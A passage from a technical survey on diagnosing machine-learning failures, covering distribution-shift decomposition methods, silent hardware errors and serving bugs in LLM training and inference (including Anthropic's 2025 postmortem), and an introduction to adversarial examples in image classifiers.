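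### DISDE: comparing shared inputs

Real inputs have many features, so analysts can rarely list the groups and their error rates as in this example. Cai, Namkoong and Yadlowsky (2023), in *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift*, introduced a method called DISDE (Distribution Shift Decomposition), which compares the old and new relationships only on inputs that are reasonably common in both datasets. If $p(x)$ and $q(x)$ are the densities of input $x$ in the training and new data, the density of the shared distribution is

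$$s(x) \propto \frac{p(x)\,q(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}$$

which is small wherever either density is small.

In the age example, the shared distribution is 64 percent young and 36 percent old. The model's error on it is 10.4 percent under the old relationship and 14 percent under the new one. DISDE then moves from the training data to the new data in three steps:

- from 8 to 10.4 percent, as the mix changes from the training mix to the shared one (2.4 points);
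- from 10.4 to 14 percent, as the relationship changes on the shared inputs (3.6 points);
- from 14 to 20 percent, as the mix changes from the shared one to the new one (6 points).

DISDE attributes 8.4 points in total to the mix and 3.6 to the relationship. These are close to the Shapley values here, though DISDE does not average over orders.

With real data, the analyst trains a second classifier to tell training inputs from new ones. Inputs that are hard to classify this way are the kind found in both datasets. If the datasets are the same size, the analyst weights each training example by the probability that it came from the new data, and each new example by the probability that it came from the training data. The weighted average losses then estimate the two middle numbers. This requires some labeled new data, but far less than training a new model would.

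Cai and colleagues used DISDE to find out why DANN, a method intended to cope with domain shift, had failed. The task was to classify land use in satellite images. The training images dated from before 2013 and the new ones from 2016 or later, and the mix of world regions also differed. DANN trains a network so that its internal representation of an image gives little indication of whether the image is old or new. They used DISDE to compare these representations instead of the images.

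| Source of the drop in accuracy (points) | Ordinary training | DANN |
|---|---|---|
| More of the harder inputs already common in training | 2.82 | 0.25 |
| Changed relationship on shared inputs | −0.04 | 5.29 |
| Inputs rare or absent in training | 4.62 | 1.49 |

As intended, DANN cut the loss due to changed inputs from about 7.4 points to 1.7. But the total drop was almost as large, because similar representations now had different labels in the old and new images. Although the shift in the world was the same for both networks, the damage is attributed almost entirely to covariate shift without DANN and mostly to concept shift with it, because the networks represented the images differently.

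DISDE can also help engineers choose a repair. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment using only people aged 25 or under, then tested it on the general population. Accuracy dropped by about 17 points, nearly all of it on inputs that were rare or absent in training. They concluded that they needed data on older people, and training on all ages raised accuracy on the general population from 66 to 73 percent. When young people were only overrepresented in the training data, reweighting that data was enough to raise accuracy from 69 to 80 percent. Rarer inputs again accounted for the largest part of the drop (5.15 points, against 2.03 for common but harder inputs), so an engineer could not have decided between collecting data and reweighting from the largest term alone.

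### Shapley values over causal mechanisms

DISDE gives one figure for the relationship and two for the mix of inputs, but it does not identify which variables were responsible. *Why did the Model Fail?* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) divides the change more finely with a causal graph, which has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. Each variable has a mechanism, which is its distribution given its direct causes. In a hospital, one mechanism might be the distribution of patients' ages, and another might be the distribution of vital signs for patients of a given age.

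For each combination of mechanisms, the method estimates the model's performance on a hypothetical population in which those mechanisms come from the new setting and the rest from the old one. It does this by reweighting examples from the old setting, using weights from classifiers trained to distinguish the two settings. It then computes each mechanism's Shapley value. Ten mechanisms produce 1,024 combinations, so Zhang and colleagues use approximations when the graph is large.

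They tested the method on a model that predicts deaths in intensive care. The model was trained on hospitals in the American Midwest and tested in the South with a sample of only 250 patients. Its performance was measured by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for a death, 0 otherwise), so lower is better. The score rose by 0.0366, and the method attributed 0.0108 of this, or 29.5 percent, to the difference in patients' ages.

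The result partly tests the method, because Zhang and colleagues had created the age shift by removing some of the older patients from the Midwestern data. When they added data on older Midwestern patients and retrained, the gap between the regions shrank by 36.6 percent, which was better than retraining on the merged data from both regions.

*Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (Gordaliza, Molchanova et al., 2025) applied a similar method without adding an artificial shift. The models outlined multiple sclerosis lesions on brain scans of 53 patients from four centres. Seven people drew the reference outlines. When a model trained on one person's outlines was tested against another's, differences in annotation accounted for 7.4 percent of performance on average and differences in the scans for 1.6 percent. When the images came from a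 different centre, the scans accounted for 6.5 percent and the annotation for 2.6 percent.

Individual results vary widely around these averages. The 7.4 percent average has a spread of plus or minus 8.9, so it is a poor guide to any single pair of annotators. Disputed labels can also be a form of domain shift. If a new annotator outlines the same scans differently, $P(Y\mid X)$ changes, which is concept shift, but an engineer who trusts the first annotator more might call the new outlines corrupted.

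### SHIFT: subgroups and variables

An average can also hide a large drop in performance for one group of people. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) introduces SHIFT, a framework that looks for such groups and then for the variables that could explain the drop. An expert first chooses the smallest subgroup and the smallest drop worth investigating, so that the tests do not flag trivial changes.

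The analyst splits the data in two, uses one part to find a subgroup where performance seems to have dropped, and uses the other to test whether the drop is larger than chance would explain. SHIFT runs this test separately for covariate shift and concept shift. If either test finds a large drop, SHIFT then tests individual variables or small sets of them. For age, for example, it estimates how performance would have changed if the distribution of age had shifted while the other variables kept the same relationship to age as in the old data. If this change accounts well enough for the drop in every subgroup above the minimum size, SHIFT flags age as a possible explanation.

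SHIFT flags a variable when the test fails to rule it out. The test can rule out few variables when the sample is small, so a long list of flagged variables may just reflect a lack of data. Singh and colleagues therefore have a human expert decide which flagged variable is the real cause.

One study examined a model that predicts whether patients will have an unplanned return to hospital. When the model was moved from an academic hospital to a safety-net hospital, which treats many patients with little or no insurance, its accuracy fell by 6.1 percent on average and by 15.4 percent in a subgroup containing 41.8 percent of the new patients. The top variable for both covariate shift and concept shift was the number of visits to the emergency department.

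Singh and colleagues suspected that the two hospitals defined this variable differently, because a change in definition would alter both its distribution and its relationship with the outcome. They checked the code that extracted the records and found that it counted visits differently at each hospital. After they corrected the extraction, the drop due to covariate shift was no longer significant in any subgroup. The patients did differ between the hospitals, but an important part of the problem was a fault in the data pipeline, as in the streaming example.

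For the standard two-way split between covariate shift and concept shift, Singh and colleagues use a fixed order in which the mix of inputs changes first. On the age example, the formulas used in these methods give different answers:

| Method | New mix (points) | Changed relationship (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Relationship first | 10 | 2 |
| Mix first, as in SHIFT | 6 | 6 |
| DISDE | 8.4 | 3.6 |
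| Shapley values, as in Zhang and colleagues | 8 | 4 |

All four add up to 12. More data would not bring them closer together, because each exactly answers a slightly different question.

### Unseen inputs, unmeasured variables and assumed causes

An analyst can't tell whether a relationship has changed for inputs that never occurred in the training data, because there is no earlier data to compare. If the training set had included no old patients, for example, nobody could tell from the data whether a 30 percent error on them arose because the relationship had changed or because the model had never learned about old patients. Chen and Xia (2026) prove in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* that the usual measure of concept shift can take arbitrary values in such cases, so no amount of data is enough to estimate it.

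DISDE compares the relationship between inputs and labels only on inputs that occur in both settings, so it is invalid if there are none. Zhang and colleagues assume that the old data cover everything that can occur in the new setting. Chen and Xia propose a measure that pairs new inputs with nearby training inputs and compares the labels within each pair. It is well defined even when the two sets of inputs don't overlap, but it depends on how the analyst measures distance. If the closest match for a 50-year-old is a 25-year-old, a difference in their labels may reflect their ages rather than a changed relationship.

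A model can also lose accuracy in a new domain because its data omits a relevant variable. Cai and colleagues trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia. It was 70 percent accurate there but 61 percent accurate in Maryland. DISDE attributed 6.3 points of the drop to a change in the relationship between the input variables and employment, and about 2 points to a different mix of people. The researchers had deliberately left out education. People in Maryland tend to be better educated, so people who looked the same in the data had different chances of having a job in the two states. When the researchers added education and retrained the model on West Virginia data, its accuracy in Maryland rose to 70 percent.

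DISDE's result was correct given the variables in the first dataset, because the relationship conditional on those variables had changed. But an analyst who read it as a real difference in how the two job markets work could have spent money on a large new survey in Maryland when one more column was enough. More generally, *Multiply-Robust Causal Change Attribution* (2024) points out that a causal reading of such figures assumes there is no unmeasured common cause.

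Even with every variable measured, the answer can depend on the causal graph. Zhang and colleagues show this with a model that predicts $Y$ as $\phi X$ and is scored by squared error. Suppose that $X$ causes $Y$, and the average of $X$ moves from $\mu_1$ to $\mu_2$. Or suppose that $Y$ causes $X$, and the average of $Y$ moves by the same amount. With the same random variation in both cases, the loss changes by

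$$(1-\phi)^2(\mu_2^2-\mu_1^2)$$

whichever story is true. All of the change should go to the distribution of $X$ in one story and to the distribution of $Y$ in the other. Observational data alone generally can't show which way the arrow points, so someone has to supply that knowledge.

SHIFT doesn't need a full causal graph, so it is easier to use when the full graph is unknown. In exchange, it searches only a limited set of candidate explanations, which may not include the true one.

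### Which kind of shift is most common

The best evidence on this comes from tabular data, such as census records. *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) used DISDE to compare models across American states, cities and years, on data about income, public health insurance, moving house, taxi trips and traffic accidents. Accuracy dropped by more than 8 points in 169 pairs of settings, and concept shift accounted for most of the drop in at least 80 percent of them (the paper gives both 80 and 87.2 percent).

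Among natural comparisons, covariate shift was prominent only in those between different years. For public health insurance from 2010 to 2017, for example, concept shift accounted for only 13 percent of a 6.4-point drop. To study a strong covariate shift, the researchers had to create one by training mainly on young people and testing mainly on older ones.

*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* (2024) examines 7,650 pairs of settings and also finds that concept shift is more common in tables. All of its data come from three census datasets that Liu and colleagues also used, so it adds little variety to the evidence. *Beyond Reweighting* (2024) studies whether experimental findings carry over to new populations. In two large replication projects, differences in the participants' recorded characteristics explained only a limited part of the variation in results.

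Images seem to be different because a photograph usually contains most of what a person needs to label it, so the same picture tends to get the same label everywhere. Zhang and colleagues tested tumour classifiers on tissue images from five hospitals and attributed most of the drop in accuracy to covariate shift. This is only a tendency, since for the brain scans, changing the annotator mattered more than changing the scans.

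How common concept shift is in tables also depends on which columns the tables contain. Liu and colleagues trained a model to predict income in California and tested it in Puerto Rico. Accuracy fell by 10.3 points, and using DISDE, they attributed 89 percent of the drop to concept shift. When they added a census variable that records how well people speak English, the drop shrank to 2.1 points.

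## Corrupted models and faulty serving software

Adebayo and colleagues reset a model's weights on purpose, which is the textbook case of model corruption, but similar faults also happen by accident. *Towards Understanding Bugs in Distributed Training and Inference Frameworks* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) describes a bug in Colossal-AI, a library for training large models on many chips, that created part of a language model without properly loading its pretrained weights. *EKKA* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where serving software split a model across two groups of chips and never loaded the output layer's weights on the second, so the model kept running but gave incorrect answers.

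An engineer can find such a fault by comparing the weights in memory with the saved ones, but a model can misbehave even when the two match. A chip may have made arithmetic mistakes during training, so the saved weights are themselves wrong. Or the weights may be fine, but the server that uses them calculates wrongly or sends a request to the wrong machine. Model corruption therefore has to cover faults in the loaded weights, in the training computation and in the serving system.

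| Level | What is wrong | What an engineer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Stored or loaded weights | The model uses some other $\theta'$ in place of the trained $\theta$ | The weights in memory and the saved weights |
| Arithmetic during training | Training itself arrives at a different $\theta$ | The training run and an exact repeat on healthy chips |
| Serving | $\theta$ is intact, but the server does not compute $f_\theta(x)$ as intended | The server's results and those of a trusted program |

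### Silent hardware errors

A silent hardware error occurs when a chip produces a wrong result without raising an alarm. Engineers call this "silent data corruption", although the training data may be clean. Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) explain in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* that memory usually stores extra bits to correct one flipped bit and detect two, but these bits do not catch mistakes made during a calculation. Such mistakes can come from wear or from manufacturing defects that testing missed. In *SDCs in the Wild*, Zheng, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs) at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. Tests before deployment had revealed only a quarter of the errors, and 40 percent appeared after about a year of use.

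Any one chip is unlikely to fail in this way, but large training runs use thousands of chips for weeks or months. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (Ma, Pei et al., 2025) reports that Meta attributed six interruptions in 54 days of training to silent errors, and that Google estimated one occurred every week or two while it trained its Gemini models. *Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng et al., 2026) reports 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours at ByteDance. On a cluster of 10,000 GPUs, that rate would mean one incident about every eight days, which fits Google's estimate.

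These errors are hard to reproduce. Lei and colleagues ran the same small training program 50 times on a faulty GPU, and only one run went wrong. They traced the fault to a matrix multiplication whose correct result was about $-8.58 \times 10^{20}$. The GPU occasionally returned a number near zero, a large number with the wrong sign, or infinity. It made these errors only for inputs within certain ranges, so a standard test using inputs outside those ranges could easily miss them.

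A faulty chip often causes symptoms that look like a software bug. Zheng and colleagues describe a case in which a chip made a mistake while assigning inputs to different parts of a model, and the program crashed several lines later because two arrays had different sizes. The 2019 classification by Humbatova and colleagues puts mismatched arrays under "Tensors and inputs", so an engineer who relied on it would have looked for a defect in correct code. ByteDance's engineers often spent days or weeks looking for software bugs before they suspected a chip.

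Another case involved sudden jumps in the training loss. Engineers started ten runs from the same saved state, and the loss jumped in six of them, at different steps. A bug in the code would normally have caused a jump at the same step each time, so the variation suggested a hardware fault.

Testing every chip finds only some of the defective ones. Zheng and colleagues found that artificial stress tests caught fewer than 40 percent of defective GPUs, while Lei and colleagues found that a standard diagnostic tool caught about 70 percent. Both studies come from ByteDance, so the difference probably reflects the choice of tests and GPUs. Zheng and colleagues had more success rerunning the exact training job that had failed, with the same data, and comparing its output bit by bit with that of healthy machines.

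### Training on faulty machines

To find out how silent errors affect a model, Ma and colleagues obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests and paired each with a healthy machine. Both machines in a pair trained the same model on the same data in the same order. The researchers made the calculations fully repeatable, so any two healthy machines gave identical results and every difference was due to a hardware error.

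At each step, training calculates a gradient, a list of numbers showing how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight. In the worst step on the worst machine, the error was 5.1 percent of the gradient's size. The training loss on every faulty machine was nearly identical to the loss on its healthy partner, but their models' weights gradually diverged. Most of the models diverged at similar rates, although some machines made far more errors than others. Ma and colleagues concluded that an error mainly pushes training onto a slightly different path, and that ordinary training then increases the difference between the two models' weights.

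They also fine-tuned a language model, Mistral-7B, on six sets of multiple-choice questions. Most of the models trained on faulty machines did about as well as those from healthy machines. On CosmosQA, a test of reading comprehension, the loss jumped suddenly on three machines. Two recovered, but on the third the jump came near the end of training, and the model's accuracy was zero, compared with 90.8 percent for the model from the healthy machine paired with it. The same machine produced normal models on two other tasks that the paper reports in detail.

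The experiments used single machines and fairly short training runs, so they give little idea of how often a large run would collapse. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, another study on real faulty hardware, found that the damage correlates strongly with how stable the training is to begin with.

### Which errors do lasting damage

Researchers can't choose where an error occurs on a real faulty machine, so three studies from 2026 planted errors, mostly by flipping bits in the numbers that a model calculates during training.

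Language models often train with a 16-bit format called bfloat16, which stores a number as a sign, a fraction and an exponent, roughly

$$\pm\, 1.\text{fraction} \times 2^{\text{exponent}}$$

Flipping a bit in the fraction changes the number slightly. With the exponent's bits numbered from 0, flipping bit $j$ from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by $2^{2^j}$, which is 256 for bit 3 and more than 4 billion for bit 5. When Altenbernd and colleagues flipped one bit position at a time while training a small model, flips in the fraction or the sign had no noticeable effect. Flipping exponent bit 3 or 4 raised the final loss, and flipping any of the three highest exponent bits produced results that weren't valid numbers.

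The studies agree less about which part of the calculation is most sensitive. Each training step has a forward pass, which calculates predictions and the loss, and a backward pass, which calculates the gradient.

| Study | How errors entered | Most sensitive | Less sensitive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altenbernd and colleagues | Bit flips inside matrix multiplications, on a single GPU | Backward pass | Forward pass |
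| Tyagi and colleagues | Error patterns from simulated chip defects, on one GPU of 16 | Forward results, and gradients passed from layer to layer | Gradients of the weights |
| Xia and colleagues | Bit flips in the results of each part of a layer | Queries and keys in the forward pass, and nearly every part of the backward pass | Most other parts of the forward pass |

The second row comes from Tyagi, Hukerikar and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-PRISM*, and the third from Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *TrainSDC*.

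Some of the disagreement is due to the number of GPUs. When 16 GPUs share the work, the training program averages their weight gradients, which reduces an error on one GPU to a sixteenth of its size. With a single GPU, the error keeps its full size. But Altenbernd and colleagues point out that if one GPU returns infinity, the average is infinite too. A common safeguard then scales the whole gradient down to zero, and the work of all the GPUs in that step is lost.

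An attention layer weighs the parts of a text by comparing numbers called queries and keys. Xia and colleagues found that errors in the queries and keys hardly affected the loss at first but left it furthest from normal at the end of training. The layer converts the comparisons into shares that add up to one, which limits how far a wrong comparison can disturb the output, but the model still draws on the wrong parts of the text and learns from the result. Errors in most other parts of the forward pass caused a large jump in the loss that faded as training went on. An engineer who watches for such jumps would therefore miss some of the errors with more lasting effects, while catching many whose effects fade.

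Tyagi and colleagues completed 7,664 training runs of two small GPT-2 models, simulating one permanent defect in each run. Depending on the model and number format, 57 to 76 percent of the runs ended with a perplexity within 1 percent of normal. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. Defects that caused an error in at most 1 percent of steps did not detectably worsen perplexity. Earlier defects did more damage than later ones. In the kind of failure that was hardest to notice, the loss looked normal throughout while the weights drifted steadily away from those of the fault-free run.

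When engineers do notice an error in time, the repair can be simple. Altenbernd and colleagues watched for sudden changes in the size of the weight updates and repeated the latest step after each one. In a model with 60 million weights, planted errors raised the final loss from 3.50 to 3.61, equivalent to losing 3,000 to 4,000 of 10,000 training steps. Repeating the suspect steps brought the loss back to 3.50. The planted errors were much more frequent than errors in real clusters. The researchers also switched them off while repeating a step, so a chip that keeps failing would be harder to deal with.

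### Corrupted or merely different?

Comparing a deployed model with the one that training produced can't reveal errors that occurred during training, because both models contain them. A fault-free version to compare against usually doesn't exist, since few developers would train a large model twice to check for such errors.

Even with a fault-free copy for comparison, a difference in the weights is weak evidence of damage, because changing the random seed, the number that determines the order of the training examples, also produces a different model. On CosmosQA, one of the faulty machines in Ma and colleagues' study changed 6.2 percent of the model's answers, while a new seed on a fault-free machine changed 6.7 percent. Apart from the model that collapsed, hardware errors changed no more answers than reshuffling the data did, and reshuffling isn't considered corruption.

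Xia and colleagues turn this idea into a test. They repeat the training several times without planted errors and record $E$, the largest difference in final loss between any two of these clean runs. Then they calculate

$$\frac{L_{\text{fault}} - L_{\text{clean}}}{E}$$

where the two losses are those at the end of the faulty run and a clean one. A ratio above 1 means that the faulty run ended further from its clean counterpart than any two clean runs did from each other. The result depends on how many clean runs there are, since a few runs will probably understate the normal variation.

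Whether a model counts as damaged or merely different also depends on what the researchers measure. Tyagi and colleagues chose their 1 percent limit for perplexity because clean runs varied by about that much. Yet some models with near-normal perplexity were less accurate than fault-free ones on two language tests, one of which asks for missing words in children's stories.

The chip was faulty in each of these cases, whatever happened to the model. It seems reasonable to call a model corrupted only if it does worse than models from clean runs on something its users care about. By that standard, the model with zero accuracy was corrupted, but most of the other models that Ma and colleagues trained on faulty machines were not. A developer still has good reason to replace the chip, because the next error could come at a worse moment.

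### Three faults in Anthropic's servers

In August 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models began to complain about worse answers. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and settings used to serve the models, none of which involved damaged weights.

The first fault was in routing. From 5 August, about 0.8 percent of requests to the Sonnet 4 model went to servers set up for a forthcoming option to handle much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how the system distributed requests sent more of them to these servers, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, 16 percent of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the first, so some users had a run of poor answers while others noticed nothing. About 30 percent of users of Claude Code, Anthropic's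 programming tool, had at least one message misrouted. Anthropic corrected the routing on 4 September, though the fix took longer to reach other companies' platforms.

The second fault was a misconfiguration that Anthropic introduced on 25 August on servers that use TPUs, Google's AI chips. A language model writes by repeatedly calculating a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) and then choosing one. An optimisation meant to speed up the servers sometimes gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context. People who wrote in English occasionally got Thai or Chinese characters in the reply, and some code contained obvious syntax errors. Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September and added a test for unexpected characters.

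Engineers had seen signs of the third fault in December 2024, when they noticed that the TPU servers sometimes dropped the most probable token, even at the setting where the model should always choose it. They added a workaround, and later found a cause in the way the servers rounded numbers. The model calculated probabilities in a 16-bit format, but the compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for the chip, converted some operations to 32 bits to save time. Near 0.3, neighbouring 16-bit values are about 0.002 apart, so probabilities of 0.3000 and 0.3004 round to the same value, but they remain distinct in 32 bits. Two steps could therefore identify different tokens as the most probable, and the servers could then drop the token that should have ranked first.

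In late August 2025, the engineers rewrote this code to remove the mismatch. They also took out the workaround because they thought they had fixed the underlying fault, but the workaround had been hiding a second fault. To save time, the servers used an approximate method to find the most probable tokens. This method was supposed to risk mistakes only among the least probable tokens, but a compiler fault sometimes made it return completely wrong results, depending on the model's configuration and how many requests the server was processing together.

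This fault was hard to diagnose because it appeared or disappeared depending on unrelated details, such as which operations ran before it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Anthropic confirmed that the fault affected Haiku 3.5 and believed it also affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3, but could not reproduce it on Sonnet 4. Engineers reversed the change and switched to an exact method.

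The August rewrite corrected the rounding problem but exposed an older fault in the approximate method. A patch for another problem had happened to hide this fault until then. Because the failures began with the rewrite, their timing alone would wrongly suggest that the rewrite had introduced the fault.

### Why the tests missed the problem

Anthropic checked changes with benchmarks, safety tests and spot checks, and tried them on small groups of servers or users first. These checks missed the problem partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a stray token need not spoil the final answer. The test scores were also noisy. Suppose a model normally gets 80 percent of questions right on a test with 500 questions. Chance alone gives the score a standard deviation of

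$$\sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{500}} \approx 0.018$$

or 1.8 percentage points. If 0.8 percent of the questions went to the wrong server and every one of those answers was wrong, the score would drop by only about 0.6 points. Nobody could reliably see that in a single test.

User complaints were more informative but hard to interpret. Each fault had different symptoms on different platforms and at different rates, so together they looked like random variation. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. When complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the engineers did not at first connect them with that day's routine change. Anthropic has since developed tests that are better at telling working from broken systems, and decided to run them continuously on the servers that customers use. (Its postmortem of April 2026 concerns failures between working parts.)

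All three faults count as model corruption only if the category includes the whole computation that serves the model. The routing fault fits even this broader category loosely, since the servers may have worked exactly as configured, but for a different kind of request. The other categories fit worse, because the users' questions hadn't changed and nothing was wrong with the training data.

### What symptoms reveal about causes

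Two studies from 2025 looked at much larger collections of bugs in this kind of software. In *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied the programs that run trained language models and return their answers. They randomly sampled resolved bug reports for five popular engines, including vLLM and llama.cpp, and had 929 bugs after removing unsuitable reports. Two people sorted the bugs by symptom and root cause and agreed closely, with kappas of 0.93 for symptom and 0.87 for root cause.

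They found six types of symptom and 28 root causes, and sorted the causes into five groups. The "Functionality" group covers mistakes in the engine's own algorithms and code. The "Environment" group covers missing libraries and incompatibility with particular chips or software versions. The table gives the number of bugs for each combination of symptom and cause. Some bugs appear more than once because they had several symptoms or causes.

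| Symptom | Functionality | Environment | Configuration | Input and output | Resources |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | 245 | 237 | 153 | 16 | 22 |
| Unexpected output | 88 | 15 | 26 | 13 | 3 |
| Feature fails | 52 | 24 | 33 | 9 | 3 |
| Abnormal performance | 28 | 11 | 14 | 1 | 7 |
| Hang | 13 | 15 | 14 | 2 | 1 |
| Silent error | 8 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 1 |

Knowing the symptom barely helps an engineer guess the group. Guessing "functionality" every time would be right in 434 of the 1,058 cases, or 41 percent. The best strategy that uses the symptom is to guess "environment" for a hang and "functionality" for everything else, which would be right in 436 cases, only two more.

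The symptom gives some indication of the cause. Functionality accounts for 61 percent of the cases with unexpected output but only 36 percent of the crashes, so an engineer who sees strange output has more reason to start with the engine's own code. But functionality is only one of five broad groups, and it contains nine root causes.

Yu and colleagues reached a similar conclusion from 308 resolved bugs in DeepSpeed, Megatron-LM and Colossal-AI, three frameworks for training and running large models across many chips. The four most common symptoms were crashes, incorrect functionality, failure to build the program and poor performance. The leading causes included misuse of library functions, wrong configuration, incorrect implementation and missing checks. Almost every type of cause could produce any of the four symptoms.

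In one example from the study, DeepSpeed mixed up two 16-bit formats when it sent data between machines. This produced infinite gradients, which triggered warnings about a feature that was switched off. The person who reported the bug suspected the warning system, which was working properly. Finding a cause can be much harder than fixing it, since 48 percent of the fixes in the study changed ten lines of code or fewer.

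Like the 2019 classification, both studies leave out undiagnosed faults. This omission probably matters most for silent errors, which make up only about 1 percent of the symptoms Liu and colleagues counted.

### Tracing silent errors with Ekka

Gu and colleagues searched for silent errors, in which an engine keeps producing output but the output gets worse. They found 90 in two popular engines, vLLM and SGLang, and studied the 70 that developers had resolved. The most common symptom, at 43.8 percent, was lower accuracy on standard tests. Other symptoms were nonsensical output and different outputs for identical inputs.

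The engine's general code accounted for 30.6 percent of the causes, its implementation of a particular model for 25.5 percent, low-level chip routines for 24.5 percent, and rounding for 19.4 percent. The rounding cases involved no mistake in the logic. These shares are consistent with a total of 98 cause labels, so some errors probably had more than one.

Some of the individual errors show how little the model and the symptom reveal together:

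| Model and engine | Symptom | Cause |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, vLLM | Lower accuracy | Every layer could see only nearby text, when only some should have been restricted |
| Gemma 3, vLLM | Lower accuracy | The engine left out the marker that begins a text |
| Gemma 3, SGLang | Nonsense | The limit on how much nearby text a layer could see had the wrong value |
| Qwen3.5-4B, SGLang | Garbled text | One part of the program passed the wrong arguments to another |
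| Qwen3.5-4B, SGLang | Incorrect results | Some chips never loaded the output layer's weights |

The first error lowered Gemma 3's score on a common-sense test by nearly 30 percent, and developers spent months misdiagnosing it. The model's answers looked plausible. When asked to add up a sandwich order, it got each item's price right but then added the wrong numbers and answered 100 dollars, whereas the same model running on a trusted program answered 29 dollars.

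Gu and colleagues built a tool, Ekka, that largely ignores the symptom and compares calculations inside the model. It runs the same input through the suspect engine and a trusted program. Language-model agents work out which parts of the two programs correspond, and write code to put their intermediate results in the same form. Ekka then calculates an error ratio for each part:

$$R = \frac{\lVert X_T - Y_R \rVert}{\lVert X_R - Y_R \rVert + \epsilon}$$

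Here $X_T$ is the suspect engine's result, $X_R$ is the trusted program's result at the same low precision, $Y_R$ is the trusted program's result at full precision, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. The denominator measures ordinary rounding error, so a part that works correctly has a ratio near 1. As in Xia and colleagues' test for training, a difference counts as damage only if it is large compared with normal variation.

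In correct engines, 99 percent of the ratios for each model were below about 1.41. In nine engines with known errors, the ratio at the faulty part ranged from 3 to more than 1,000. An error usually affects everything calculated after it, so Ekka looks for the earliest part where the ratio rises above 1.5 and stays high. A brief rise is more likely to mean that it has matched the results incorrectly.

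On 17 known errors, Ekka included the faulty part among its three suspects 80 percent of the time on the first attempt, at an average cost of about 30 dollars. On nine of these errors, it succeeded 84 percent of the time, compared with 60 and 48 percent for two general coding agents using the same language model. It also found the causes of four unresolved errors, and the engines' developers confirmed all four.

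The researchers could reproduce all 17 errors on their own machines, and all were in the code for particular models or in low-level routines. Ekka is less suited to faults in how an engine schedules requests, and to faulty chips, which may produce the correct result on the next run.

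## Adversarial examples: defect of the model or property of the data?

The serving faults at Anthropic and in vLLM made a program compute something other than the trained model. A classifier can also fail when the program runs the trained model correctly and the picture looks normal. An attacker can cause this with an adversarial example, an input changed slightly to make a model get it wrong, though a person sees no relevant difference.

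Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give the usual formal definition. For a classifier $f$, an input $x$ and a small bound $\varepsilon$, the altered input $x + \delta$ is an adversarial example if

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_p \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(x+\delta) \ne f(x)$$

In a targeted attack, $f(x+\delta)$ must also equal a label the attacker has chosen. The subscript $p$ sets how we measure the size of the change. With $p = \infty$, no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$. With $p = 2$, the square root of the sum of the squared changes may not exceed $\varepsilon$.

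The formula uses the bound in place of a person's judgement that the picture still shows the same thing, so $\varepsilon$ has to be small enough that no permitted change could turn a picture of a dog into one of a bird.

### Many small changes

Suppose a linear classifier multiplies each of 10,000 inputs by a weight, adds up the results, and answers "bird" if the total is positive and "dog" if it is negative. Every weight is either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.02 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.02. All the changes now push the score the same way, and it rises by

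$$10{,}000 \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 2$$

A dog that scored −1 now scores +1, and the classifier calls it a bird. If the attacker had chosen the direction of each change at random, most of the changes would have cancelled out, and the typical shift would have been $\sqrt{10{,}000} \times 0.01 \times 0.02 = 0.02$ instead of 2. A classifier can therefore be robust to random noise and still be easy to attack.

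Although neural networks are not linear, an attacker can calculate how a small change in each pixel affects the loss, just as training does for each weight. The standard attack, projected gradient descent, takes many small steps in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If a step leaves the permitted region around the original picture, the attack moves back to the nearest permitted point.

### Trying the four categories

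Adversarial examples change the input, as domain shift does, but the usual check for domain shift could miss them. Engineers compare new inputs with the training inputs, and an adversarial picture is much closer to some ordinary photograph than two ordinary photographs usually are to each other. We could still treat the attacked pictures as a new distribution, which would formally be covariate shift because each picture keeps its correct label. However, an attacker designs different pictures for each model, so this distribution depends on the model under attack, unlike the patient population at a new hospital.

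Data corruption describes adversarial examples poorly because the training labels are right and the training pictures are undamaged. Model corruption describes them no better, because the weights in memory are the ones that training produced and the server uses them correctly.

Adversarial examples might be classified as spurious correlation, but only if the model relies on a correlation in the training data that it shouldn't. Researchers have argued since 2019 about whether it does.

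Classifying the attack is easier than saying where the model's vulnerability came from. In the NIST scheme, it is an attack by someone who controls the inputs to a finished model. The change to the picture is an external fault, like the lawn behind the bird.

### Predictive but fragile features

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, trace the vulnerability to patterns that really do predict the label. Their argument has three premises:

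1. Some features of real data predict the label on new examples but are fragile, so a tiny change to the input can reverse them.
2. Standard training rewards a feature only for predicting the label, so models use fragile features as readily as sturdy ones.
3. Adversarial perturbations work by reversing the fragile features that a model uses.

If all three are true, a model can be vulnerable without any mistake in its data or its training code.

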